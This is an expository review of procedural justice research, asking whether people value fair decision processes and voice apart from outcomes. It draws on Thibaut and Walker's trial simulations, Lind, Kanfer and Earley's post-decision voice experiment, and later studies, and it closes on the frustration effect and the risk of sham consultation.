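# Procedural justice research: whether people value fair process apart from outcomes

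## What procedural justice research asks and how it measures the answer

Procedural justice research studies how people judge the way an authority makes decisions about them, and whether that judgment matters to them apart from the result. It took shape in the 1970s, when the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments on legal disputes. Before then, psychologists studying justice had mostly asked whether people got a fair share. The research then spread from courts to policing, workplaces, taxation and public policy. By early 2005, one psychology database contained almost 700 articles with "procedural justice" in the abstract (MacCoun, 2005, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*).

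If people care about the process as well as the result, a court or agency may have reason to pay for a hearing even when it doesn't change the result. Otherwise, the court or agency loses nothing by using the cheapest procedure that gets the results right.

### One refusal, two procedures

Suppose a homeowner asks her town for a permit to add a second storey, and the town refuses. In one version, an official reads the file and sends her a letter of refusal. In the other, the planning board invites her to a hearing, where she shows her drawings and answers a neighbour's objection, and then sends the same letter.

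The hearing is part of the *actual procedure*, the arrangement the town uses to decide, which the town (or an experimenter) can change. The hearing gives her *voice*, the chance to state her views or evidence to whoever decides. Thibaut and Walker called this process control and distinguished it from decision control, a say in the decision itself, which she lacks in both versions. The psychologist Robert Folger introduced the name "voice" in 1977, as Bobocel and Gosse recount in *Procedural Justice*.

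*Outcome favorability* is how far a decision gives a person what she wanted, whatever her reasons for wanting it. The permit refusal is equally unfavorable with or without the hearing. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, give the example of people who oppose a congestion tax because they think it hits poor drivers hardest. The tax is an unfavorable outcome for these people even if their objection is unselfish.

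*Distributive justice* is the fairness of what each person receives, which is separate from whether they wanted it. If the town has let every other owner on the street build upwards, the refusal looks unfair as well as unwelcome. But if the extra storey would put the house next door in permanent shade, she may be disappointed and still concede that the result is fair. *Procedural justice* is the fairness of the way the town decided, as judged by the people the decision affects. *Perceived fairness* is the rating one of them gives it, such as 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Colquitt, in *Organizational Justice*, distinguishes two questions people ask about an event, "Was that good?" and "Was that fair?", and points to hundreds of studies in which the answers differ.

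Some authors use one term for both the fairness of an outcome and its material benefit. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, distinguish the two but combine them as "outcome favorability" because they overlap so much. A result reported for outcome favorability may therefore be based on either.

*Decision acceptance* is the homeowner's willingness to go along with the refusal, which a researcher can measure by what she says or by whether she appeals. *Legitimacy* is her belief that the board has the right to decide and that people ought to obey it. She shows the *fair process effect* if she takes the refusal better after a process that seems fair to her.

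### Leventhal's six criteria

A hearing is only one of the things that might make a procedure seem fair. Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, named six. He had little research to go on and was largely speculating, though Bobocel and Gosse judge that later studies have borne him out. The psychologist Tom Tyler turned the list into interview questions for people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. The right-hand column gives the questions from Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*

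| Criterion | What it demands of a procedure | What the Chicago interviewers asked |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Like treatment across people and over time | How did your treatment and outcome compare with your past experience, your expectations, and what others get? |
| Bias suppression | No self-interest or fixed preconceptions in the decision-maker | Did your race, sex, age or nationality affect the result? Did the authorities favor one side? Were they honest, and did they try to be fair? |
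| Accuracy | Good information and informed opinion behind the decision | Did the authorities get the information they needed? Did they try to bring the problem into the open? |
| Correctability | A way to change or reverse a wrong decision | Do you know of an agency to which you could have complained? |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of everyone the decision affects | How much opportunity did you have to present your case, and how much influence over the decision? |
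| Ethicality | Agreement with accepted moral standards | Were the authorities polite, and did they show concern for your rights? |

Some of these choices of measure are debatable. Here politeness is the measure of ethicality, but other researchers treat respectful conduct as a separate kind of fairness, called interactional justice. Rose's *Just a Thought?* focuses on how differently researchers get from an abstract idea to a measure of it.

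The criteria can conflict. A judge who fits each sentence to the individual offender may decide more accurately but less consistently. The criteria also differ in importance. Four studies before Tyler's had found that people look mainly for consistency, but it is not among the seven considerations that he found to contribute independently to fairness judgments in Chicago.

Parts of the list concern outcomes, which makes it harder to use the list to test whether process matters apart from them. Accuracy means a procedure's capacity to produce good decisions, and consistency covers what people receive as well as how officials treat them. Someone who rates a procedure poorly on either one may be complaining about the result.

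### The actual procedure and the perceived one

A hearing can formally give an applicant voice, meaning a chance to present his case, and still leave him feeling unheard. MacCoun describes a case in Los Angeles in which city council members ruled against a strip club owner after visibly ignoring his lawyer's presentation.

Writers in the field often use "procedural justice" for both the procedural arrangements and people's feeling that they are fair, partly for convenience. In their classic 1988 book, Allan Lind and Tyler described procedural justice as high or low when they meant that people felt the process was fair or unfair, and explained that they wanted to avoid "awkwardness of expression". Esaiasson and colleagues quote the passage and acknowledge doing the same in their introduction. The theory also encourages this usage because it concerns perceived fairness. Tyler, in *Mechanisms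 of Legal Effect*, defines the field as the study of people's subjective evaluations of procedures, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld state in a footnote that they mean perceptions throughout.

Convenience probably plays a part as well. Researchers can easily survey a thousand people about whether a process was fair, but changing the process requires an experiment or a cooperative authority. Esaiasson and colleagues reviewed 500 journal articles in 2009 and found 52 in which researchers had experimentally varied the actual procedure, three of which examined decision acceptance.

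People who feel fairly treated accept decisions more readily, but a town cannot conclude from this that holding hearings will win acceptance, because the hearings first have to change how people feel. Sometimes a change in conduct barely affects those feelings. In *Citizens' Subjective Experience and Police Action*, Worden and McLean (2017) tested whether police officers' behaviour in encounters affected citizens' judgments of fairness. They found that unfair behaviour lowered the judgments somewhat and fair behaviour raised them very little. Ratings of fairness may also partly reflect the outcome, since losers tend to think worse of a procedure than winners do.

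### Three tests of valuing process apart from outcomes

The claim that people value process independently of outcomes can mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not support the others.

*The fixed-outcome test* gives everyone the same result and varies the process. For example, researchers might refuse all the applicants but grant half of them a hearing. If those who had a hearing take the refusal better, the result cannot explain the difference. But the test does not show why the hearing helped. Thibaut and Walker thought that people want control over the evidence because it improves their prospects of an equitable result. A homeowner who thinks this way values hearings as a means to good results, and losing once need not change her mind. Or she may take the hearing as evidence that the refusal was probably correct.

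*The no-influence test* lets people speak only after the decision has been made. The board votes on Monday, tells the homeowner it has voted, and hears her on Tuesday. Researchers call this noninstrumental voice. If it still improves her reaction, and she believes the vote is final, she cannot be responding to hope of changing this decision. She might still hope to do better next time, or take the board's attention as a sign that she matters in the town.

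MacCoun describes a real case that comes close. Lawyers in an injury suit had worked out a settlement without their clients present, and the plaintiff's lawyer feared that she would reject it because she still hoped a court would hear her. So the judge, robed as if for trial, had her testify from the witness stand in an otherwise empty courtroom. Afterward, she agreed to the settlement. Unlike the homeowner, she could have refused, and a single anecdote has no comparison group. But the case shows why some scholars worry about noninstrumental voice, which an authority can grant while giving up almost nothing.

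The *trade-off test* measures how much people will give up for a fair process. For example, the homeowner might choose between a 60 percent chance of a permit without a hearing and a 50 percent chance with one. If she chooses the hearing, she values it at least as much as a ten-percentage-point better chance of getting the permit. Her choice doesn't show why she values the hearing, and the test works only if she knows and believes the odds.

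People choosing a procedure in real life rarely know their odds. In the 1980s New Jersey introduced non-binding arbitration, with short informal hearings, for car accident suits worth up to $15,000. Officials expected it to clear the backlog of trials. Instead, MacCoun reports, the share of cases that ended in private settlement fell from 92 to 45 percent, and cases took longer to close. Litigants told interviewers that telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning or keeping costs down. MacCoun concludes that people chose arbitration because they valued the process, which seems a fair reading of the surveys. But nobody held the payoffs constant, and some litigants may have expected more from an arbitrator than from the other side's insurer.

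In the price test, people also choose before they know the outcome, whereas ratings are given afterwards. Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind found in 1999 that people beforehand preferred the procedure that seemed most likely to get them the best result, but afterwards judged procedures by how well they had been treated. The two measures can therefore favor different procedures, and MacCoun sees no obvious way to say which represents what people really want.

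### Four kinds of study

In a laboratory experiment, researchers assign people at random to different procedures and record how they react. Jerald Greenberg paid participants fairly or unfairly for clerical work, varied the soundness of the performance measure and the tact of the experimenter, and measured how much money people took beyond what he owed them. Random assignment lets researchers conclude that the procedure caused the difference, at least for small stakes and an authority whom the participants will never meet again.

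In a vignette experiment, people respond to a description of an event instead of a real one. Esaiasson and colleagues asked people to imagine a decision on banning religious symbols in their local schools and to say which outcome they wanted. They then varied who made the decision and what it was. This method lets researchers study public decisions that they could not assign at random, and it shows how people say they would respond.

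In surveys of people with real cases, the stakes are real. In the spring of 1984 Tyler reached 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and analysed the 652 who had had substantial dealings with the police or courts in the past year. Nearly half of these had called the police for help, and most of the rest had been stopped by an officer or had gone to court. Such a survey can show that fairness ratings and reactions are correlated, but not that the treatment caused either of them, because the researcher did not assign the treatment. Interviewing the same people twice helps establish which came first, but an unmeasured third factor could still have caused both.

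In a field trial, an authority changes its actual procedure for some real cases, preferably chosen at random, and researchers compare those cases with the rest. Field trials give the best evidence of a reform's effects, but it is often less clear which part of the reform caused them, and a real authority can seldom keep outcomes equal for the sake of a study. The label also covers a range of designs. Esaiasson and colleagues ran nine field experiments that they concede could equally be called laboratory studies carried out in the field.

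### Effect size, mediation and interaction

With enough participants, a researcher can detect a difference too small to matter. The *effect size* is how large a difference is or how strong a link is. Experimenters often calculate it by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around the average. If applicants who had a hearing rate their acceptance at 4.5 on average, those who had none rate theirs at 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1, the effect size is 0.5.

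Survey researchers more often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common. In Tyler's Chicago data, outcome favorability correlated with the fairness judgments at .34 on average, and distributive fairness correlated with procedural fairness at .61, which is about 12 and 37 percent of shared variation. People evidently distinguished all three, though they separated the two kinds of fairness less sharply than they separated fairness from favorability.

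To compare several influences at once, researchers use standardized path coefficients, which give the expected change in one measure, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation and the others are held constant. Lind and colleagues did this in 1993 for litigants in nine states who had to choose between accepting an arbitrator's award and going to trial, a decision with real consequences. The coefficient for acceptance was .47 for judgments of procedural fairness and .20 for the size of the award. MacCoun, who reports these figures, warns elsewhere in his review against such comparisons, because measurement error and the range of cases in the sample both affect the result. The comparison may also favor fairness because a fairness rating can reflect anything a litigant liked about the case, while the award is a single number.

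*Mediation* means that one thing affects another through something in between. If a hearing raises perceived fairness by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.5, then the hearing raises acceptance by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 through perceived fairness, a weaker effect than either of the two it combines.

Correlations among procedural fairness, legitimacy and acceptance do not show which causes which. Using a 1987 national survey of Americans, the political scientist James Gibson found correlations of .42 between fairness and legitimacy, .15 between legitimacy and acceptance, and only .05 between fairness and acceptance. He concluded that legitimacy makes procedures look fair. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that if fairness affects acceptance through legitimacy, the correlation between the two should be .42 × .15, or about .06, which is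 close to what Gibson found. MacCoun sides with Tyler because of later evidence, and thinks that causation almost surely runs both ways. Gibson's three correlations fit either view, because the expected figure would also be about .06 if legitimacy produced both the fairness judgments and the acceptance.

In an *interaction*, the size of one effect depends on another variable, called a moderator. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found across 45 samples that the process typically matters more when the outcome is bad. In Greenberg's experiment, people stole most when unfair pay came with an unfair procedure. Averages can hide interactions. If the town refuses half of its applicants, and a hearing raises acceptance by one point among those refused but has no effect among the rest, pooling everyone gives an average effect of half a point, which is wrong for both groups.

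## Control over the process: Thibaut and Walker's experiments

Thibaut and Walker built their theory on the difference between process control and decision control. The hearing gives the homeowner only the first. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, gives their fuller 1978 definition of process control as control over developing and selecting the information on which the decision will rest. This includes control over the investigation, so someone who may speak at a hearing but cannot demand documents has only partial process control.

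Thibaut and Walker assumed that any control the disputants give up passes to the third party. If the homeowner and her neighbour disagree about the shade a second storey would cast and bargain until they agree, they keep both process control and decision control. In an *adversarial* procedure, the model for courts in the United States and England, each side investigates and presents its own case, and a judge or jury decides. In an *inquisitorial* procedure, the usual model for continental Europe, an official collects the evidence, hears the neighbours when he sees fit, and decides. Neither kind of trial gives the disputants decision control, so comparing the two should show how much they value process control.

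### The espionage trial

In their 1975 book, Thibaut and Walker first asked when people want a third party to decide a dispute. According to a 1977 review by the psychologist Diamond and the legal sociologist Zeisel, participants wanted more third-party control when time was short, when a standard for resolving the dispute existed, and when they were competing with each other. But the rules of the experiment prohibited compromise, whereas most real litigants with competing interests settle before trial. Diamond and Zeisel therefore think this part of the book contributes little to understanding how people resolve such conflicts.

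The trial experiments are more informative. In the best known, which Walker, Stephen LaTour, Lind and Thibaut published in 1974, the experimenters accused participants of illegal business espionage in a simulated case. They led some participants to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and told the rest nothing about their guilt. They then tried the participants under an adversary or an inquisitorial procedure and announced a verdict of guilty or not guilty. Afterwards the participants and a group of observers said how satisfied they were with the proceedings and how fair the procedure seemed.

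The experimenters varied the verdict independently of the procedure, so they could compare people who had lost under each system. They also varied guilt, which helps to separate a fair outcome from a favorable one. A participant who believes he is guilty may concede that a conviction is fair even though it is unfavorable, while an acquittal would be favorable but undeserved.

Participants and observers both favored the adversary trial. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) later summarized the finding that people see a procedure as fairer when it lets them express their views and argue their case, even when it leaves them with a poor outcome.

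A follow-up experiment, *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* (1980), addressed the concern that people rate a procedure by whether they won. The experimenters led 111 male undergraduates to believe that they faced a charge of which they knew they were innocent. Some rated the trial before they heard the verdict and others after it. The earlier ratings could not reflect the verdict itself, though they could reflect what the students expected it to be. The students saw the adversary trial as fairer, and its verdict as fairer, more satisfying, more accurate and less biased.

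The accuracy ratings are odd if the effect held among the students who were convicted, because each of them knew that the verdict was wrong, whichever procedure had produced it. Rating it as more accurate after an adversary trial would mean that the procedure had influenced their view of the outcome. It would then be hard to separate the fairness of the procedure from the fairness of the outcome in people's answers. Thibaut and Walker recognised that the two could overlap in perception even though they are separate in fact, since a court can convict a guilty person by a flawed procedure.

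### Three differences between the trials

Besides letting the defendant present evidence, the adversary trial had two attorneys instead of one, put one of them on the defendant's side, and let the defendant choose that attorney. Any of these features might have produced the preference. LaTour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, tried to find out which one mattered. Each of his 99 participants, male undergraduates who believed they were innocent, went through one of four procedures. These ran from a single investigator to two investigators, then to adversary attorneys whom the experimenter assigned, and finally to adversary attorneys with the defendant choosing his own.

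Only the full adversary procedure, with all three features, made defendants significantly more satisfied with the procedure than a single investigator did. The same was true of their satisfaction with guilty verdicts. Defendants also rated both the procedure and the verdict higher when they were found innocent, so the outcome still mattered.

Diamond and Zeisel describe the book's chapter on these features differently, reporting that each one raised participants' satisfaction by the same amount. The two accounts may be compatible. LaTour had only about 25 defendants for each procedure, so three equal increases could each have been too small to distinguish from chance even if their total was not. He also added the features in a fixed order, so the experiment did not measure how much choosing an attorney matters to a defendant when the attorney works for the court.

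Among the 124 observers, by contrast, only the number of attorneys made a significant difference, not whose side the attorney was on or who had picked him. Process control explains this poorly, because a second attorney gives the defendant no more say over the evidence. Observers may have thought that two people would give a more balanced account than one. If so, some of the observers' approval of the adversary procedure in the espionage trial had little to do with control.

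Another of the book's experiments fits the theory badly. Thibaut and Walker compared a very active judge with a very passive one, expecting participants to report less control when the judge intervened. But the judge's activity had no effect on how just the proceedings seemed. Perhaps participants barely noticed the loss of control or did not mind losing it to a judge.

### Why people would want process control

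Thibaut and Walker's explanation is *instrumental*, meaning that people want process control because of the outcomes it helps them get. Bobocel and Gosse note that Thibaut and Walker drew on equity theory and related theories of social exchange, in which outcomes are the main source of satisfaction and perceived fairness.

The argument starts from a dispute in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither the homeowner nor her neighbour will accept a solution merely because the other calls it correct, so they have reason to let somebody else decide. But a judge knows only what he hears, and each party knows things about their own situation that an official might never think to ask about. By controlling the evidence, the homeowner can present these facts in their full context and so keep an indirect influence over the decision. On this account, she judges the adversary procedure fair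 because it gives her the best chance of an equitable result once she has handed over the decision.

Disputants who prefer a procedure may want a fair result or just a good one for themselves. In 1974, Thibaut, Walker, LaTour and Pauline Houlden studied this question using the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people judge principles of justice without knowing what position they will occupy. Some participants knew which side of a dispute they would be on, and others had to choose a procedure before they knew. According to Diamond and Zeisel, participants on both sides preferred the adversary mode, as did those behind the veil.

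The review essay *The Origins and Consequences of Procedural Fairness* (1990) gives a less flattering reading. Participants in the disadvantaged role, and those behind the veil, more strongly preferred procedures that help the disadvantaged party, while participants in the advantaged role preferred procedures that help the advantaged party. The two descriptions need not conflict, because people could well agree on the adversary mode overall and still favour procedures that serve their own interests. This self-interest does suggest that the disputants were thinking about more than equity.

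Process control is a sensible means to a fair result only if partisan evidence leads to decent decisions. Thibaut and Walker's own experiments had mixed results on this. In one, participants played attorneys who spent points to buy facts about a case. Attorneys rewarded for their client's success bought more facts than court-centered attorneys when only a quarter of the facts favored the client. They also presented the facts with more bias. Sevier describes a related experiment by Lind, Thibaut and Walker in which partisan attorneys passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their clients, while neutral investigators passed on favorable and unfavorable facts in nearly equal proportion.

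Partisan presentation reduced the influence of preconceptions. Thibaut and Walker read half of their decision-makers a series of earlier cases, most of which had involved unlawful conduct. All of the decision-makers then heard fifty short factual statements about a new case, evenly divided between the two sides. The earlier cases swayed them more when a single presenter read all the statements than when a prosecutor and a defender each read half. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what they hear from partisans but are less wary of a presenter who seems neutral. A defendant whose case looks bad might therefore be right to want an adversary trial purely as a means to a better outcome.

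### Disputes over facts and disputes over shares

In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker argued that the right division of control depends on the type of dispute. In a *cognitive conflict*, whose aim they called truth, everyone gains from the correct answer. Their model case was scientific inquiry, and they were writing amid proposals for a "science court" to settle scientific questions bearing on public policy. In a *conflict of interest*, whose aim they called justice, any solution gives one party more at the other's expense, and people judge the decision by how it divides things between the parties.

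Thibaut and Walker thought an inquisitorial procedure suited the search for truth because one investigator with a single search strategy is more likely to find the relevant information, and can keep track of it more easily, than two parties each looking for what helps them. In a conflict of interest, they accepted the risk that partisans might bias the evidence because the parties would have more influence and would find the resolution fairer. They put all litigation in this category, even a trial over who committed a crime, reasoning that the state and the defendant want incompatible outcomes. For the rare dispute that requires both truth and a fair resolution and also affects the wider society, they proposed two stages, one to establish the facts and another to decide each party's share.

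It seems wrong to treat all litigation alike. Sevier describes a car crash case that reached the Michigan Supreme Court in 1959, about whether a driver had been careless in crossing a junction. Visibility and the other car's speed were matters of fact, but one judge called the ultimate question, whether that car was an immediate hazard, "a matter of human judgment".

Sevier also ran three experiments on how the public sees these disputes. People thought a murder case about who did it was mainly about truth, and cases that required comparing someone's conduct with a standard were mainly about justice. Within a single trial, they thought the liability phase was mostly about truth and the punishment phase mostly about a just allocation. They saw inquisitorial procedures as concerned with accuracy and adversarial ones as concerned with procedural justice. They were more willing to treat a tribunal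 and its decision as legitimate when the procedure matched the purpose of the dispute.

These findings support Thibaut and Walker's idea of matching procedures to disputes, but count against their advice to resolve every legal dispute adversarially. They also limit what the espionage trial can establish. If people sometimes prefer that an official control the evidence, then they value process control in some disputes and not in others, as one would expect if they want it as a means to an end.

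### What the person deciding wants

Houlden, LaTour, Walker and Thibaut (1978) examined how preferences for procedures depend on the division of process control and decision control. Their study is one of several early ones suggesting that decision-makers give more weight than disputants do to instrumental matters such as control over the decision. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) count it among the studies that show strong links between liking a procedure and instrumental variables such as a favorable outcome or control over the outcome.

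A judge could give litigants much of his control over how evidence is presented without losing any power to decide the case, and they would think better of the trial. But judges and officials usually design the procedures, and a judge who cares mainly about keeping the final say may see little point in giving up this control.

### Students, simulations and the European trial

Nearly all of this evidence comes from undergraduates playing roles. Diamond and Zeisel wonder whether college students are less willing than other adults to hand over power to a third party. They also point out that the student attorneys had only one case to win or lose. A real public defender with a weak case might seek a plea bargain and turn to clients he has a better chance of helping.

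Another possible explanation is that Americans may find adversary trials fair because they grew up with them. According to Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994), the early participants were American students, mostly of European descent, but replications in Western Europe showed only minor differences. Familiarity therefore cannot fully explain the preference.

Diamond and Zeisel mainly object to the procedures used in the experiments. In real European courts, lawyers propose most of the evidence and may question witnesses once the judge has finished. The experiments sometimes replaced this with a judge who learned about the case only by questioning the parties and decided for himself when he had heard enough. Diamond and Zeisel call these extremes "parodies of the real world". Their objection seems decisive against the book's conclusion that the Anglo-American system is superior to the continental one.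 It weakens the psychological finding much less, because an exaggerated contrast is a reasonable way to learn whether process control matters at all. But the size of the effect in the laboratory is then a poor guide to how much a court would gain from a modest reform. Sevier cites work by William Austin and Joyce Tobiasen in which people found inquisitorial procedures just as fair as adversarial ones, provided they believed officials carried them out reasonably.

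### The three tests

The experiments pass the fixed-outcome test because people rated the adversary trial as fairer even when the experimenters held the verdict constant. However, the experimenters measured opinions in simulated cases and did not follow anyone who had to live with the decision.

The defendants' side of the case was presented before the verdict, so they had good reason to think the evidence would affect the result, even though the experimenters had already arranged it. Their preference for process control is therefore what the instrumental theory predicts, and it cannot show whether they would have wanted a say that came too late to help them. Later researchers had to separate voice from influence to find out.

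The experiments also don't meet the trade-off test. Students gave up nothing by choosing the adversary trial, and nobody told them that their chances of winning were the same under each procedure. A student who chose it may have valued being heard, or may have thought it gave him the best chance of winning.

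## Voice that cannot change the decision

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated voice from influence in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). MacCoun singles out the paper as perhaps the most direct study of whether people value being heard when it is too late to change the decision.

### A goal of ten schedules

The 179 students in the experiment did a simulated job in which the experimenter set how many schedules each had to complete. Everyone ended up with a goal of 10. The experimenter simply assigned it to one group. He told a second group that the goal of 10 was final but that he would welcome their comments. He listened to them, then repeated the goal in what the researchers call "a calm and reassuring tone". He gave a third group a tentative goal of 12, listened to their opinions, and then lowered it to 10.

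| Average rating | No voice | Voice after the decision | Voice before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure | 2.43 | 3.15 | 3.70 |
| Fairness of the goal | 2.11 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Acceptance of the goal | 4.33 | 5.67 | 5.93 |

Students who spoke after the decision rated the procedure 0.72 points fairer than students who never spoke. Their comments could not change the goal, so a natural reading is that the 0.72 points measure the symbolic value of voice, the value people place on simply being heard. Speaking before the decision added another 0.55 points. On the same reading, these points measure the instrumental value of voice, the added value of a real chance to influence the decision. The symbolic part would then be 0.72 out of 1.27, or 57 percent of the total effect on procedural fairness. The same calculation gives 51 percent for the fairness of the goal and 84 percent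 for acceptance.

The last figure would interest an employer because, going by these averages, listening to people after the decision produced most of the acceptance that listening before it did, without the experimenter conceding anything.

But the 0.55 does not isolate the effect of having a chance to influence a decision. The third group also watched the goal drop from 12 to 10, which proved that speaking had worked and made 10 look lenient by comparison. Their ratings might also have risen if the experimenter had cut the goal without asking anyone. Separating these effects would take at least two more groups, one that spoke beforehand and got no concession, and one that got the concession without speaking.

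### Did the students believe it was final?

The symbolic part has a different problem. Students who spoke after the decision reported more control than students who stayed silent, although they had none. The three conditions explained 19 percent of the variation in fairness ratings. Once the researchers statistically removed felt control, the conditions explained only 3 percent. So most of the effect on fairness went together with a feeling of control, as the instrumental theory would lead one to expect. (Earlier correlational work by Earley and Lind, in 1987, had suggested the opposite.)

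Perhaps the students did not quite believe the experimenter and hoped that he would relent, or at least go easier on them later. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, cite work by Debra Shapiro and Jeanne Brett indicating that people who speak after a decision often think their words may still affect what they get. If the students thought so too, they still hoped for influence after the experiment had removed it, and the no-influence test depends on removing both.

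It's also possible that students who liked how the experimenter treated them gave higher ratings on every question, including the one about control. In that case, statistically removing felt control also removes part of the effect the researchers were trying to explain. The same students gave both ratings, so the drop from 19 to 3 percent is consistent with either explanation.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley concluded that voice makes a procedure seem fairer "even when there is no chance of influencing the decision". This holds for students who actually had no chance, but the experiment doesn't establish that it holds for students who believed they had none.

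In a smaller experiment for the master's thesis *Action or opportunity*, Avery (2000) varied whether 100 undergraduates had an opportunity for voice and how useful voice would be. Having the opportunity predicted their fairness ratings, but whether they used it did not. Perceived usefulness helped predict whether they spoke. If this carries over to the planning board, the homeowner might skip the hearing because she expects it to change nothing, yet still think better of the town for offering it.

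### Voice and the expectation of winning

If people value voice because it gets them better outcomes, giving them voice should make them expect better outcomes. According to Hildreth and colleagues, nobody had tested this directly, by varying voice and asking people before they learned the result how well they expected to do.

In the first study, 129 undergraduates had five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box. A judge would rate their creativity, and the top half of those present would win $5. The experimenter said that participants normally explain why their ideas should count as creative. Some of the students then did so on a form. The others were told that the experimenter was skipping this step, and they wrote about their hometowns instead.

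Only half could win, so giving everyone a say could not improve everyone's chances. But people often forget that an advantage doesn't help them if their rivals have it too. In a 2003 study by Paul Windschitl and colleagues, students gave themselves a 70 percent chance of beating a fellow student at a quiz on TV sitcoms, and a 6 percent chance if the quiz was on the plants of the Amazon. Voice worked in the same way, with students who had made their case expecting to do about 0.6 standard deviations better than those who had not. They also rated the procedure as fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale.

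Thibaut and Walker were therefore right that voice raises people's expectations of success, but those expectations don't seem to be why voice makes a procedure look fairer. They barely correlated with perceived fairness (.035 in the first study and .115 in the second), and they didn't explain the effect of voice on fairness in either study.

The second study had 355 participants and two groups without voice. With one of them the experimenter openly withheld voice, as before. With the other he never mentioned it. The participants gave these ratings before they heard the result:

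| Average rating | Voice | Voice never mentioned | Voice openly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success (standardized) | 0.26 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Fairness of the procedure (1 to 8) | 6.58 | 6.28 | 6.09 |
| Feeling valued (1 to 8) | 5.63 | 5.49 | 5.23 |

The people who heard nothing about voice had the lowest hopes of winning, yet they thought the procedure fairer than did the people who knew they weren't getting a voice. Neither difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so this is also evidence against the instrumental theory, but only weak evidence.

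Feeling valued helped explain the effect, as the group-value account of procedural justice predicts, but only in the comparison with people who knew the experimenter had withheld voice. The evidence is fairly weak, because one question asked how fairly the experimenter had treated people and another asked whether he cared about their well-being, and anyone who liked him would probably answer both favorably.

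The study also doesn't rule out one version of the instrumental theory. Thibaut and Walker thought that people want an equitable result, which is different from expecting to win. A participant might believe that a judge who has read her explanation will score her work more accurately, and still think she will probably lose. This belief would directly raise her fairness rating, because one of the questions asked whether the judge would evaluate the work fairly. The study is evidence against only the self-interested version, in which voice seems fair because it seems to make winning more likely. And because participants made their case before the judging, the study cannot show how they would have reacted to voice that came too late to affect the decision.

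After the results came in, winning mattered more than voice. In the second study, the outcome explained 7 percent of the variation in people's feelings about the experiment and the experimenter, and voice explained 2 percent.

### How big is the effect?

In both of these studies, voice explained about 3 percent of the variation in perceived fairness, against 19 percent in the 1990 experiment. People with voice gave fairness ratings about 0.4 standard deviations higher than people who knew they were missing out on it. When the comparison group had heard nothing about voice, the gap was about 0.26 and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of what researchers call the benefit of voice may therefore be a negative reaction to being denied it.

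The designs differ enough to account for part of the gap between 3 and 19 percent. No participant in the creativity contest saw an authority back down after hearing their views. But early experiments with modest samples also often give larger effects than later ones. The usual remedy is a direct replication, which repeats the original procedure with more people. Ideally, researchers also preregister it by committing to an analysis before they collect data. There appears to be no large or preregistered direct replication of the 1990 experiment.

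A replication would need to be much larger than the original. If voice after the decision raises perceived fairness by a third of a standard deviation, roughly the effect of voice before the decision in the creativity contests, an experiment would need about 145 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With about 60 in each group, as in the original study of 179 students, an experiment would miss the effect more often than not.

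Many studies offer less direct support by varying voice in other settings or asking people how much of it they had, but their findings are not uniform. Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues (1996) acknowledge in *Elaborating Procedural Fairness* that some conflicting data had called the role of voice into question. MacCoun nonetheless cites their article as evidence that people like even an inquisitorial procedure better when it gives them a chance to speak. It seems safe to say that voice usually makes a procedure look fairer, but it is much less certain how much it does so when people are sure it cannot change the decision.

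### When voice makes things worse

Folger had already found an important exception in the 1977 work that introduced the term "voice." People who had voice but repeatedly got bad outcomes reacted worse than people who had never had voice. Researchers call this the *frustration effect*.

Referent cognition theory, Folger's later theory of resentment, suggests that this happens because people are most discontented when they can easily imagine a better outcome and see little justification for the one they got. A hearing may give the homeowner a justification for the first refusal, since the board has at least heard her reasons. By the third refusal she may suspect that it never listens. She can also picture the better outcome clearly, because she has described it to the board three times.

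Other people's opinions might add to this. In a 1979 experiment, Folger and three colleagues found that people's judgments of an unequal allocation depended partly on what others thought of it. A homeowner whose neighbours all say the board has treated her badly may take less comfort from her hearing.

The students in the 1990 study spoke once and heard one unwelcome answer, so their ratings cannot show how long the benefit lasts. The creativity contests cannot show this either, because people lost at most once. In those contests, voice helped losers about as much as winners, with no sign of a backlash. Frustration probably develops only over repeated encounters, which are part of many real relationships with authority. A worker may sit through a consultation every year, and a town may hold hearings on the same road for a decade.

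### Sham voice

The experimenter in 1990 told the students openly that they could not change the decision. An authority can instead make up its mind and then let people think their input may still count. Lind, Kanfer and Earley worried that if people rate a procedure as fairer for letting them speak even when they know they have no control, they would do so even more when the authority hides this from them. They also suspected that such concealment was more common in real life than hearings held openly after the decision.

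The psychologist Ronald Cohen had raised this concern in *Procedural Justice and Participation* (1985), writing about companies that invite employees to take part in decisions. He argued that because employers and employees have conflicting interests, an employer may offer limited participation as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment". MacCoun extends the warning to authorities in general. They can easily offer courtesy and a hearing, which can distract people from unfair or biased outcomes. He recalls an insurance executive who wanted fewer contested claims and asked him and another justice researcher how to make meetings between clients and claims adjustors more formal.

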